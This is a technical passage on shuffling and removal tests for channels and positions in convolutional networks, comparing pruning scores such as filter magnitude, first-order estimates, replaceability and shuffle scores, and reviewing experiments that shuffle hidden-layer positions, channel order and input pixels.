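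Compensation elsewhere in the network can hide a channel's importance when the channel is shuffled, just as it can when the channel is removed. If two classes are equally common, shuffling the channel across images gives about half of the images the signal of their own class and half the signal of the other. The class signal vanishes on average, as it would if the experimenter had removed it, so a part of the network that compensates in proportion to the lost signal offsets the same share of the loss.

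The evidence for counterweights comes from language models, and channels in a convolutional network may not behave the same way. The compounding that Kousar and Zia measured in an image classifier is consistent with the remaining blocks compensating for a missing one, but it doesn't show how they do so. To look for a counterweight, an experimenter can run the shuffle twice, once normally and once with a suspected later unit held at its original values. If the damage is much larger the second time, the later unit was compensating for the shuffle in the first run.

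## Whether shuffling and removal tests predict what can be pruned

Shuffling or removing channels one at a time gives an engineer a ranking to use in choosing which to prune. This ranking may be a poor guide to accuracy after pruning, because the tests measure each channel's effect on the current network, while pruning deletes many channels together and then retrains the rest.

### The pruning cycle

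Structured pruning usually goes like this:

1. Score every channel of a trained network, often with the help of a few thousand images.
2. Delete the lowest-scoring channels, together with the weights that lead into and out of them.
3. Train the smaller network a little further, which engineers call fine-tuning.
4. Repeat until the network is small enough or has lost too much accuracy.

The cycle can also run without software. *A hardware-implemented adaptive pruning neural network* describes a circuit that ranks filters by the electric current they produce, disconnects the weakest and fine-tunes the rest.

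Engineers can delete a fixed share of each layer or apply one threshold to the whole network. *BASC* (2026), a compression method for networks whose units communicate in pulses, deletes a fixed share $r$ of each layer, so a layer of $C$ channels keeps $\max(1, \lfloor (1-r)C \rfloor)$ of them. At 90% deletion, the first layer of LeNet-5, which has six channels, would keep 0.6 of a channel. This rounds down to zero, so the rule keeps one.

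Deleting channels removes a larger share of the parameters than of the channels. Halving the number of channels in both convolutional layers of the textbook LeNet shrinks the second layer from 2,416 parameters to 608, about a quarter of the original, because each remaining filter also loses half of its inputs.

### Four ways to score a channel

The simplest score is a filter's magnitude, for instance the sum of its squared weights. It requires no images, but it does not account for how strongly the filter's inputs vary or what the next layer does with the filter's output.

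A first-order score estimates how much the loss, the error that training minimises, would change without the channel. Setting an activation $a$ to zero changes it by $-a$, so the loss $L$ changes by approximately

$$-a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

One forward and one backward pass per image give this estimate for every channel at once. However, it is only a linear approximation of the change in loss. Suppose the output equals $a$, the target is 2 and the loss is the squared error. At $a = 2$ the slope is zero, so the estimate is also zero, but deleting the channel would raise the loss from 0 to 4.

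Reconstruction scores measure how well the remaining channels can reproduce a layer's activations. *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that selects the channels to keep with a LASSO regression, which drives some coefficients to exactly zero. *Filter Pruning via Measuring Feature Map Information* adds that the method then adjusts the weights with a least-squares fit. This is close to the deletion with refitting in which removing channel 2 of the correlated pair did so little harm.

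Other scores measure how much a channel overlaps with the rest of its layer. CHIP, also in the 2023 survey, puts the activations in a matrix with one row per channel and measures how much the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, changes when a channel's row is removed. Removing one of two orthogonal rows of length 1 lowers the norm from 2 to 1, while removing one of two identical rows of length 1 lowers it only from 1.41 to 1, so a duplicate channel gets a lower score.

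The shuffle score is closest to a fifth kind of pruning score. *PruneNet* (2020) multiplies a channel's variance by the sum of the squared weights that the next layer puts on it. In the linear case, shuffling a channel across samples produces a mean squared change in the next layer's output of exactly twice that product, so both scores rank the channels identically. PruneNet's formula takes almost no computation, but shuffling each of the 4,224 convolutional channels in VGG-16, a standard image classifier, ten times would take 42,240 runs through the test images.

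A measured shuffle does have one advantage over the formula, because it includes the effects of the nonlinearities and of all the later layers.

### Further training and joint deletions

If a third, unrelated channel of variance 1 is added to the correlated pair, so that the output is $y = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3$, shuffling gives the channels scores of 2, 2 and 0.5. An engineer who prunes the channel with the lowest score would delete channel 3. Fine-tuning cannot recover its contribution, so the output's variance falls by 0.25. Deleting channel 2 instead would reduce the variance by only 0.02 after fine-tuning.

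The other problem arises when the engineer deletes several channels using one list of scores. The earlier ten copies each have a weight of 0.1 and a shuffle score of 0.02. An unrelated channel with a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.3 scores 0.18. If only one channel can stay, an engineer who follows the list deletes all ten copies and loses a variance of 1. Keeping one copy and refitting its weight would lose only 0.09.

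Recalculating the scores after each deletion helps only if the network is also fine-tuned between deletions, because otherwise the weights on the surviving copies stay at 0.1. If fine-tuning spreads the lost weight evenly over the $m$ remaining copies, each has a shuffle score of $2/m^2$. With three copies left, that score is 0.22, higher than the unrelated channel's 0.18, so pruning removes the unrelated channel next and one copy survives.

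Scores can also account for interactions between channels. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) uses the Shapley value, a game-theory measure that averages a channel's effect over all the groups of channels that might already be missing. There are too many groups to test them all, so the paper compares approximations. Without refitting, the Shapley value would be 0.1 for each copy and 0.09 for the unrelated channel. Ranking channels by these values leads to the right choice when ten must be removed, but the wrong one when only one must, because deleting a copy does no harm after refitting. *Pruning CNN's with linear filter ensembles* (2020) switches off random groups of filters, fits a linear formula that predicts the network's performance from which filters were on, and uses the coefficients as scores.

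Interactions of this kind also occur in trained networks. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that in small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% each, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup units by measuring how much more damage a unit's removal does after the main units are removed than in the intact network. Neither result comes from convolutional channels, but the same procedure would work on them.

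### Pruning by a learned shuffle score

No published study appears to have pruned a convolutional network by its channels' shuffle scores. The nearest work concerns recommender systems, which predict, for example, whether a user will click on a video. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ShuffleGate*, attach a trainable gate $g$ between 0 and 1 to each input feature $z$. The network receives

$$z^* = g\,z + (1-g)\,\tilde z,$$

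where $\tilde z$ is the feature's value for another, randomly chosen example in the batch. A penalty on $g$ pushes every gate towards 0, while the prediction error holds open the gates of features that the network needs.

An ordinary gate simply multiplies $z$ by $g$, and the network can undo that by enlarging the next weight: a tenth of the signal times ten times the weight gives the same output. No weight can undo the mixing with another example's value. If $z$ has variance 1 and mean 0, and the target is $z$ itself, the smallest possible squared error is

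$$\frac{(1-g)^2}{g^2+(1-g)^2}.$$

The error is 0.01 at $g = 0.9$, 0.5 at $g = 0.5$ and 0.99 at $g = 0.1$. It is nearly flat at both ends, so under a moderate penalty a gate settles close to 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues observed this split, which makes it easy to decide where to cut.

Because the weights train alongside the gates, other features can take over from one whose gate is closing. The learned gate therefore reflects how replaceable a feature is, which an ordinary shuffle of a finished network can't do. Learning gates is also much faster. On Criteo, a public advertising dataset, an earlier permutation method took 7,492 seconds for 39 features, while Huang and colleagues scored 270 million individual embedding entries, the learned numbers that represent the features, within 700 seconds. They report that performance remained competitive after they removed 99.9% of the entries. On an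 industrial video platform, they cut the input dimensions to a tenth without losing performance.

*DimGrow* (Huang and Chu, 2025) uses the same gate to decide how many numbers should represent each feature. It starts with one, adds another when every gate of the feature exceeds 0.6, and drops numbers whose gates fall below 0.01. Huang and Chu mention that the gate could also act on the output of an intermediate layer, which would include a convolutional channel, but they test it only on the representations of input features. It is an open question whether the gate would work for channels. Feature maps have a spatial layout that a recommender's features lack, and batches of images are usually far smaller than the 8,192 or more examples that Huang and colleagues consider typical in their industry.

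### Relevance and replaceability

Safaai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what a pruning score should measure. They distinguish a channel's task relevance (how much it reveals about the correct answer) from its replaceability by other channels in the layer. They trained three image classifiers (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones) five times each on CIFAR-100, then computed both properties from 5,000 training images.

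For task relevance, they averaged each channel over its positions and correlated the result with the network's margin $T$, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the correlation is $\rho_{T,i}$, the relevance of channel $i$ is

$$I(T;Y_i) = -\tfrac12\ln\big(1-\rho_{T,i}^2\big),$$

or 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 for 0.9.

Replaceability combines two measures. *Input capture* reflects how strongly the channel varies, and *peer overlap* how closely it correlates with the other $N-1$ channels of its layer:

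$$I_X(i)=\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{s_i}{\sigma_0^2}\Big),\qquad \bar R_X(i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}-\tfrac12\ln\big(1-\rho_{ij}^2\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the variance of channel $i$'s values before normalization and the nonlinearity, $\sigma_0^2$ is the median of these variances in the layer, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between channels $i$ and $j$. A channel with high capture and low overlap should be hard to replace.

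However, an average overlap can miss a single duplicate. In a layer of 512 channels, a channel with one near-copy (correlation 0.99) and no correlation with the others has an average overlap of 0.004. A channel with a correlation of 0.1 to every other channel has a slightly higher average, 0.005, even though the first channel is much easier to replace using a single peer. Safaai and colleagues therefore also measured how well a few peers together could reconstruct each channel.

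Before training, channels with high input capture also tended to have high task relevance, with rank correlations of 0.71 in ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16. After training, the average correlation within a layer was 0.012, though this figure depends on the runs and the averaging. In a separate set of ResNet-18 runs, the correlation fell only to 0.22. A relevant channel therefore doesn't necessarily capture much of its input.

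To test more directly whether channels could be replaced, the team removed 2,720 channels one at a time without fine-tuning and recorded the increase in loss. They then replaced each removed channel with a linear reconstruction from eight other channels in the same layer. Among removals that raised the loss by more than 0.001, the reconstruction helped in 84.3% of cases and reversed a median of 68.7% of the increase.

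Some of this recovery may come from restoring the channel's average value, which a single constant could do. But that can't explain all of it, because recovery was greater when a channel's peers reconstructed it more accurately. Among channels of similar task relevance, the rank correlation between reconstruction accuracy and recovery was 0.218, while input capture and task relevance were almost uncorrelated with recovery.

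The simpler scores were poor at predicting which removals would do damage. Across 130,400 channel measurements, filter magnitude explained about 2.5% of the variation in damage within layers, and input capture and peer overlap together explained 3.8%. When two channels had the same input capture, removing the one with more overlap did less damage in 55.3% of pairs, which is statistically clear but only slightly better than chance.

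### The pruning comparison

The differences were larger when Safaai and colleagues pruned whole networks. They deleted between 10% and 95% of the channels using one threshold for all layers, then fine-tuned for at most 200 batches. They plotted the remaining accuracy against the share of arithmetic operations saved and reported the area under the curve, which is roughly the average share of the original accuracy that remained.

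The best replaceability score beat the best task-relevance score by 8.0 points on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2. It also did better in all 11 other combinations of networks and datasets. But filter magnitude beat the best replaceability score by 9.7 points on VGG-16. Safaai and colleagues suggest that magnitude is a good substitute for input capture in VGG-16 because its filters differ less than MobileNetV2's in how much input variation they capture per unit of weight.

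Some of the 8.0-point lead on ResNet-18 probably comes from the winning method's own rule for dividing deletions among layers. A simpler combination of the replaceability measures scored 71.3, only 1.9 points above the best relevance score of 69.4. On MobileNetV2, the simpler combination scored highest, so the evidence for replaceability is clearer there.

A second comparison included more methods over a slightly narrower range of savings:

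| Basis for choosing channels | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best replaceability score | 66.9 | 48.3 | 42.0 |
| Best task-relevance score | 60.6 | 44.8 | 34.6 |
| First-order loss estimate | 34.9 | 48.2 | 32.9 |
| Filter magnitude | 39.3 | 56.3 | 31.3 |
| CHIP (overlap) | 13.0 | 10.8 | 28.4 |
| Random choice | 61.4 | 52.3 | 28.5 |

Random choice beat the best replaceability score on VGG-16, and on ResNet-18 it beat every method except that score. The first-order estimate is meant to predict the immediate damage that a removal test measures, but on ResNet-18 it did 26.5 points worse than random choice. CHIP's poor result does not prove that overlap is irrelevant, because a single threshold compares raw scores from different layers. If one layer's scores are low for a technical reason, the threshold can remove nearly all of that layer. Random choice avoids this because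 it thins all layers about equally.

Safaai and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings depend on how they scaled the scores, divided the deletions among layers and limited the fine-tuning. In a check with ResNet-50 on 100 classes of ImageNet, they deleted half the channels. After 50 batches of fine-tuning, accuracy was 21.5% with a replaceability method and 8.1% with magnitude pruning. After 200 batches, it was 45.9% and 22.5%, so the short fine-tuning accounts for part of the damage in these experiments.

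They also acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-100, that the information measures are approximations, and that replaceability within a layer doesn't account for compensation by later layers. Their accuracy figures also don't measure how well the pruned networks would handle blurred or noisy images.

### Random channels and shuffled masks

*Recovering from Random Pruning* (Mittal et al., 2018) compared random pruning with pruning by several channel scores, including average activation and the share of zeros in a channel. After fine-tuning, the randomly pruned networks were "not much worse" than the others. *Network Pruning via Feature Shift Minimization* (2022) found that scores helped in layers with low-dimensional features but were not substantially better than chance in layers with high-dimensional features, where the differences between scores became small.

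That paper also tested its own score, which measures how much deleting a channel shifts the distribution of the activations. Pruning in reverse order, starting with the channels that the score ranked as most important, made accuracy collapse. A score can therefore pick out channels that a network needs and still be little help in choosing among the rest.

A plain random baseline differs from a scored method both in which channels it deletes and in how many it deletes from each layer. Shuffling the mask, the list of what to keep, separates these two differences. The experimenter keeps as many weights or channels in each layer as the method did, but chooses them at random, then fine-tunes both networks the same way. If they end up equally accurate, the method found good layer sizes but not particularly good weights or channels.

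Su and colleagues (2020) and Frankle and colleagues (2021) applied this control to methods that prune individual weights before training. They found that shuffling which weights were removed within each layer hardly affected the final accuracy. Frankle and colleagues also found that the choice of weights did matter for magnitude pruning after training. For whole channels, Li and colleagues (2022) searched at random for good layer sizes and found that no score for choosing channels was clearly best.

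A newer paper reaches a similar conclusion. *S4oP* (2026) prunes state-space models, which process sequences, and claims that it matters how many channels are deleted from each layer but not which ones, because fine-tuning repairs the difference. The method chooses channels at random but deletes more from later layers, doubling the share with each layer. In a four-layer model, about 7% of the deletions would come from the first layer and 53% from the last, unless a layer ran out of channels. These layers differ from the convolutional layers in networks like LeNet, so the claim may not apply there.

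Safaai and colleagues' results give some indication of how much layer sizes matter in convolutional networks. They used the first-order estimate to set the layer sizes and input capture to choose channels within each layer. This hybrid was 14 points behind the best replaceability method on ResNet-18 but 2 points ahead of it on VGG-16. A shuffled mask would show how much of magnitude's failure on ResNet-18 is due to bad layer sizes.

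The same control would suit a first trial of shuffle scores. An engineer could prune one network by shuffle score and another at random, removing the same number of channels from each layer, then fine-tune both for the same length of time. The trial would show that shuffle scores identify the right channels to prune only if the first network then performed better than the second.

### A spectral score for redundant units

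Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, scores units by their relations to one another. Wang records every unit's values before and after the nonlinearity and builds two graphs, each linking units that respond alike. Wang then uses the graphs' eigenvectors to find the directions in which the graphs differ most. Units that hardly differ from their neighbours along these directions count as redundant. Wang deletes them in several rounds, recalculating the scores each time, and fine-tunes the network once at the end.

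The method removed 50% to 59% of the parameters from eight combinations of conventional networks and tasks. LeNet-5 on MNIST shrank from 44,426 parameters to 20,735, while its accuracy rose from 93.34% to 94.09%. AlexNet on CIFAR-10 lost 58.6% of its parameters, and its accuracy rose from 68.60% to 71.69%. The results were worse for language models. TinyLlama, a small language model, lost 52.9% of its parameters and fell from 93.0% to 87.7% on a test of recognising sentiment.

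The improvements are less impressive than they look because the pruned networks had twice as much training as the originals. Wang trained LeNet-5 for one pass through the data before pruning and one after, and AlexNet for five before and five after. LeNet-5's accuracy of 93% is also far below the 99.05% that LeCun reported in 1998, so the original network still had much room to improve.

Wang also removed small groups of units from LeNet-5 without fine-tuning. Removing high-scoring groups reduced accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than removing low-scoring groups, a small but statistically clear difference, so the score partly predicts immediate damage. But Wang reports no randomly pruned networks for comparison, and with this much retraining, a random half of LeNet-5 might have done as well.

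## Shuffling positions and channel order in hidden layers

Fine-tuning recovers much of the accuracy lost to pruning, and training can do the same for shuffling. When experimenters shuffle an entire hidden layer, the loss of accuracy therefore depends on which weights could adapt. Some experiments kept all weights fixed, some retrained only a final classifier, and some trained the whole network with the shuffle in place.

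### A new classifier on a frozen network

In 2014, Agrawal and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs and, without training it further, recorded its activations for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer at a time, using about 5,000 images, and tested it on about 5,000 others. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high if, for each kind of object, the images that contain it get the highest scores.

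They repeated this after a column shuffle, which moves positions around but keeps the values from all channels at each position together. In another version, they kept only the largest value in each channel.

| Layer | Intact | Column shuffle | Largest value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

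The shuffle reduced the score by 40% in the first layer but by only 9% in the fifth. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the location of a feature matters little for classifying images.

Keeping only the largest value also discards every position, yet it beat the shuffle in all five layers and matched the intact activations in the first. So the 10-point drop in the first layer can't be the price of losing positions alone. A better explanation is that a linear classifier can only use a shuffled channel's total. If the classifier gives channel $k$ the weight $w_k(p)$ at position $p$, its average score over all permutations is

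$$\sum_k \bar w_k \sum_p A^k(p),$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the mean of that channel's weights. Any differences between those weights only add noise. The column shuffle therefore amounts to average pooling, in which a strong response at one position gets lost among weak ones, whereas the maximum preserves it. The column shuffle's one advantage, that it keeps the channels aligned, is of no use to a linear classifier, which adds up the channels separately.

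In layers 3 and 4, each channel's maximum even worked better than the intact activations, probably because the classifier had fewer inputs to overfit. In the standard AlexNet, taking the maximum reduces the third layer's output from 64,896 values to 384.

The fifth-layer result held on ImageNet, where discarding positions lowered accuracy only from 43.2% to 41.5%. But for object detection, which requires a box around each object, mAP fell from 47.6 to 25.4. Agrawal and colleagues' detector scored candidate boxes one by one. A box around half a car contains many of the same features as a box around the whole car, so without positions the detector probably had trouble choosing between them.

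### The same shuffle at test time and in training

Fan and colleagues trained the whole network with shuffling in place, so that all its layers could adapt. Their main experiments in 2020 used VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, and CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32 photographs in 100 classes. They inserted a shuffle before each of the last four convolutions, which they called the last 30% of the layers, and compared networks trained with and without it. One version shuffled positions, and the other shuffled the channel order.

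| Shuffled in training? | Shuffled at test time? | Positions | Channel order |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 74.10% | 74.10% |
| no | yes | 23.49% | 1.04% |
| yes | yes | 74.07% | 67.56% |
| yes | no | 73.74% | 67.80% |

Shuffling positions lowered a normally trained network's accuracy by 51 percentage points, to slightly below the 25.61% that Fan and colleagues report for a simple network with one hidden layer. A network trained with the shuffle lost 0.03 points.

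The 23.49% shows that the normal network uses the positions in its last four layers. The 74.07% comes from a different network and shows that VGG-16 can learn this task without those positions. Even the unshuffled early layers of that network could have learned other weights, for example ones that extract spatial patterns before the shuffle destroys them.

Neither figure predicts the other. The normal network depended heavily on something the task did not require. A network may also ignore positions that would have helped it, and then a test-time shuffle does no harm. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026), on models that classify tissue slides, calls this "spatial blindness". It also points out that positions can carry information about the label without improving accuracy. Suppose an image has a 70% chance of belonging to class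 A when judged without positions, and that positions would raise this to 85% for half of such images and lower it to 55% for the rest. The best guess is A in every case, and it is right 70% of the time with or without the positions. A loss of 0.03 points therefore doesn't prove that the later positions held no information about the class.

A network can also retain information that its task doesn't require. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets*, studied the first fully connected layer of a network trained only to classify objects. They could still use that layer's activations to estimate the positions of landmarks and the colours of the input image.

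### Why channel order looks so important

Fan and colleagues concluded that spatial information plays a much smaller role than channel information, and suggested that a network's capacity may come mainly from the order of its channels. The table is weak evidence for this. The shuffle leaves each map intact and only connects it to the wrong weights, so reordering the weights to match would have restored the full 74.10%. The drop to 1.04%, which is chance level, shows that the weights are fitted to particular channels, but not that the network needs any particular channel, or even that the channels differ much in the information they carry.

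Training with the shuffle is also inconclusive. The channel order changed at every pass, so each input to the next layer came from an unpredictable channel, which caused the 6.5-point loss.

The two shuffles also remove very different amounts. Consider what the next convolution receives on average over all permutations, leaving aside the edges of the map and the bias. For one output channel with weight grids $H^j$, the averages are

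$$\text{positions: } \sum_j\Big(\sum_q H^j(q)\Big)\bar A^j,\qquad \text{channel order: } \Big(\sum_j H^j\Big)\star \bar A.$$

Here $\bar A^j$ is the mean of channel $j$ over its positions, and $\bar A$ is the average of all the maps. Shuffling positions preserves the average of each channel, while shuffling the channel order preserves the average at each position. In the standard VGG-16, each of the last three convolutions receives 512 channels, but pooling has shrunk a 32×32 image to 2×2. If Fan and colleagues kept that design, the position shuffle preserves 512 averages and the channel shuffle preserves four. Both shuffles also keep some other information, such as the spread of the values, but the next layer has to extract it from a noisy sum.

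The position shuffle is also mild because there are so few positions. On average, one of four values stays in place, compared with one of 512 channels. A fairer comparison would use a layer with about as many positions as channels.

Fan and colleagues tested a second way of discarding positional information, and the results fit this account. They averaged each channel over its positions partway through the network and replaced the remaining convolutions with fully connected layers, which received only the channel means. The results closely resembled those of the position shuffle. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 32×32 pixels, one such VGG-16 had 22% fewer parameters than the original and scored 46.05%, compared with the original's 46.59%.

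### Earlier layers and larger images

The position shuffle lowered accuracy more the earlier in the network it began. With the last seven of VGG-16's 13 layers shuffled in both training and testing, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 71.44%. With the last ten shuffled, accuracy was 57.05% for the position shuffle and 4.84% for the channel-order shuffle.

Shuffling a single layer did almost as much damage as shuffling that layer and all the later ones. One would expect this if the first shuffle destroys the layout, because later shuffles then have nothing left to disrupt. Later layers cannot learn to reverse the first shuffle because the permutation changes at every pass.

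Fan and colleagues varied the amount of damage by changing the block size in within-patch shuffles. In layers 8 to 14 of ResNet-50, blocks of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 gave similar accuracy, but in the first layers accuracy fell quickly as the blocks grew. Even so, a ResNet-50 trained and tested on images shuffled within 4×4 blocks lost only 4 points of accuracy.

With the whole input image shuffled, VGG-16 still reached 16.02% accuracy and ResNet-50 40.76%, far above the 1% expected from guessing. If the red, green and blue channels were each permuted separately, as the hidden channels were, the only information left was how often each intensity of each colour occurred. Both networks received the same information, but ResNet-50 was about two and a half times as accurate. Accuracy after training with a shuffle is therefore only a lower bound on what the remaining information allows, since another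 architecture might do better.

The tolerance of later layers was much less impressive on full-size ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Original | With position shuffle | Part shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.96% | 73.51% | last of 13 layers |
| ResNet-50 | 75.47% | 74.68% | last of 16 blocks |
| ResNet-152 | 77.66% | 76.64% | last of 50 blocks |

Fan and colleagues conclude that applying the shuffle in the last 30% of layers lowers the accuracy of modern networks by around 1%. That figure comes from 32×32-pixel images. On ImageNet, they shuffled only the last layer or block, and this alone lowered the accuracy of the two ResNets by about a point each. Replacing the last five blocks of ResNet-152 with averaging and fully connected layers lowered its accuracy by 0.73 points.

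They attribute the difference to the complexity of ImageNet, but map size is probably part of the reason too. For a standard 224×224 photograph, the last convolutions of VGG-16 work on 14×14 maps, which have 196 positions instead of four. The reduced ImageNet helps to separate the two explanations because it has the same subjects but small maps. Shuffling the last 30% of VGG-16 on this dataset lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, so the subject matter alone doesn't seem to make positions in later layers indispensable.

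### Detection and positions hidden in channels

Fan and colleagues also trained an object detector from scratch on PASCAL VOC. A ResNet-50 computed the features, and a small convolutional network predicted the boxes. Shuffling positions in the ResNet's last layer during both training and testing reduced the mAP from 50% to 34%.

Most of the additional mistakes were misplaced boxes. The share of correct predictions fell from 59.1% to 45.3%, while localization errors, in which the class is right but the box fits badly, doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%. The two groups together made up 73.3% of predictions before and 73.7% after, so the detector classified objects as well as it had before. It did worst on small objects, often drawing several boxes around a single object.

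It is harder to explain how the shuffled detector placed 45% of its boxes correctly. Large objects are fairly easy, because a big box near the middle of the picture is often close enough. The channels may also have encoded position. If one channel responds mainly to objects on the left and another to objects on the right, their averages indicate which side the object is on, and shuffling positions doesn't change those averages.

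Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, showed that networks can learn to encode position in their channels. They placed small photographs on a black canvas divided into a grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the occupied cell. The last step averaged each channel over all positions. The network found the right cell every time, on grids of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7. Shuffling positions just before the averaging would not have changed its answers. Fan and colleagues' description of spatial information as completely removed is therefore true of the layout within each map, but not necessarily of the positions that the channels encode.

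Networks trained for practical tasks seem to use this code as well. Islam and colleagues removed the 100 channels of a pedestrian detector that revealed most about position, and its error score rose from 30.3 to 34.4. Removing 100 random channels raised it to 31.9.

They also trained a network that shuffled the order of the averaged channels before a final linear layer:

| Grid | Finding the cell, intact | Finding the cell, shuffled | Naming the object, intact | Naming the object, shuffled |
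|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5×5 | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7×7 | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

From this they inferred that a network encodes position, but mostly not the object's identity, in the order of its channels. The number of possible answers may explain much of the difference. There are always ten object classes, while the grids have 9, 25 or 49 cells. On the 3×3 grid, where the two tasks have almost equally many answers, the shuffled network was better at finding the cell than at naming the object. If the channel order changes at every pass, the linear layer can on average use only the sum of all the channels. The earlier layers then have to encode the answer in roughly one number, and it is easier to distinguish ten levels of that number than 49.

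### Freezing the spatial filters instead

An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and different channels in a single step, so shuffling either affects the same weights. Many newer networks use *depthwise separable* convolutions, which have two steps. A depthwise step applies one small filter to each channel separately, and a pointwise step then combines the channels at each position. Researchers can therefore train the weights of one step while leaving those of the other at their random starting values. Like training with a shuffle, this tests what a network can learn to do without, but it doesn't move any values.

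Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, trained only the channel mixing or only the spatial filters in ResNets, whose convolutions they had made separable, and in ConvMixer, which is separable by design. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks that learned only the channel mixing performed nearly as well as fully trained ones, and for ResNets the gap closed as the networks grew wider. Networks that learned only the spatial filters did far worse.

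Much of the ResNet result follows from linear algebra. Cazenavette and colleagues gave every input channel nine random 3×3 filters. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, so nine random ones can almost always be combined into any other. If $R^{j,m}$ is the $m$-th random filter on channel $j$, and $W^{k,j,m}$ is the pointwise weight leading from it to output channel $k$, the two steps together apply the filter

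$$H^{k,j}=\sum_{m=1}^{9}W^{k,j,m}R^{j,m}.$$

By learning $W$, the network can produce every filter that an ordinary convolution could learn, even though the spatial filters are frozen. The layer also has many more learned weights than frozen ones. With 64 input and 64 output channels, it has 36,864 learned pointwise weights and 5,184 frozen depthwise weights.

*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) had already identified this mechanism. When spatial filters were random and frozen, four networks with suitable pointwise steps, including ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2, lost 1.6 to 1.9 points of accuracy, while networks without such steps lost at least 16.

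The ConvMixer result is stronger evidence because each channel has only one random filter, and pointwise weights cannot turn it into an arbitrary filter for the same channel. Cazenavette and colleagues report only a small gap for ConvMixer too, even on ImageNet.

Their controls show that the network still has to combine positions somewhere. When they replaced the random filters in a ResNet with identity filters, which pass each value on unchanged, accuracy collapsed. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that the later layers could do without positions, because the identity filters removed spatial filtering from every layer. In another control, all channels shared the same nine random filters, and accuracy also fell considerably. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute this to narrower coverage of spatial frequencies. But nine shared filters can be combined into any 3×3 filter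 just as well as nine separate ones, so the drop may instead mean that such a network is harder to train.

### Eight filters in place of thousands

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, replaced the spatial filters of trained networks. They compressed the filters of many published models into a one-dimensional code and drew 50 sample shapes from it. Then they repeatedly discarded the shape whose removal least harmed one network, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, and kept eight after refining the best ones. They approximated each original filter by taking the closest of these shapes, multiplying it by one number and adding another.

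The largest ConvNeXt V2 has 49,632 spatial filters. Restricting them to the eight shapes, without further training, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8%. Eight random shapes lowered it to 0.09%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The same eight shapes also preserved most of the accuracy of the smallest HorNet, a different architecture, which dropped from 82.3% to 76.0%.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced the eight shapes with idealized mathematical versions: slight blurs, differences between neighbouring pixels and a sharpening filter. They also trained the network with each set of filters frozen from the start. For ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the two papers together give both kinds of result:

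| Spatial filters | Swapped in after training | Frozen during training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (no replacement) | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Eight extracted shapes | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Eight idealized shapes | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Eight random shapes | 0.1% | not reported |

The pattern is the same as in Fan and colleagues' experiment. The trained network lost 17 points when given the idealized filters, because its other weights were fitted to the exact filters it had learned. When those weights could adapt, it lost a quarter of a point. The trained network performed very badly with the random shapes, but they might also do much better if the network were trained with them, as they did in ConvMixer.

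These results concern the shapes of the filters. They don't show whether the network needs positions, because even the restricted networks combine neighbouring pixels in every block. But the combination is often slight. Lindeberg and colleagues matched 4,176 of the network's 6,624 filters to the blur, and about half the weight of their idealized blur falls on the central pixel.

The frozen networks also benefited from earlier training. Lindeberg and colleagues assigned a filter to each channel by matching the filters of a fully trained network, and they started the remaining weights from pretrained values. The assignment therefore contained some learned spatial structure. Shuffling the filters among the channels of each layer before training would show how much accuracy depends on the assignment.

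## Shuffling the input: pixels, patches, colour and sensor channels

Experimenters can also shuffle the input image itself. Fan and colleagues did this as the extreme case of their position shuffle, and ResNet-50 still classified 41% of the CIFAR-100 photographs correctly. They drew new permutations at every pass. Scrambling every image in the same way would have left the networks far more information to use.

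### One permutation for every image, or a new one each time

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) distinguishes "shuffled pixels", where all training and test images share one random permutation, from "random pixels", where each image gets its own. For example, two 2×2 images might show a diagonal stroke (1 0 / 0 1) and a vertical one (1 0 / 1 0). Swapping the two right-hand pixels in every image turns the diagonal into 1 1 / 0 0 and leaves the vertical stroke unchanged, so a network can still learn to tell them apart. If each image gets its own random permutation, either stroke is equally likely to become any of the six arrangements of two 1s, so nothing distinguishes them any more.

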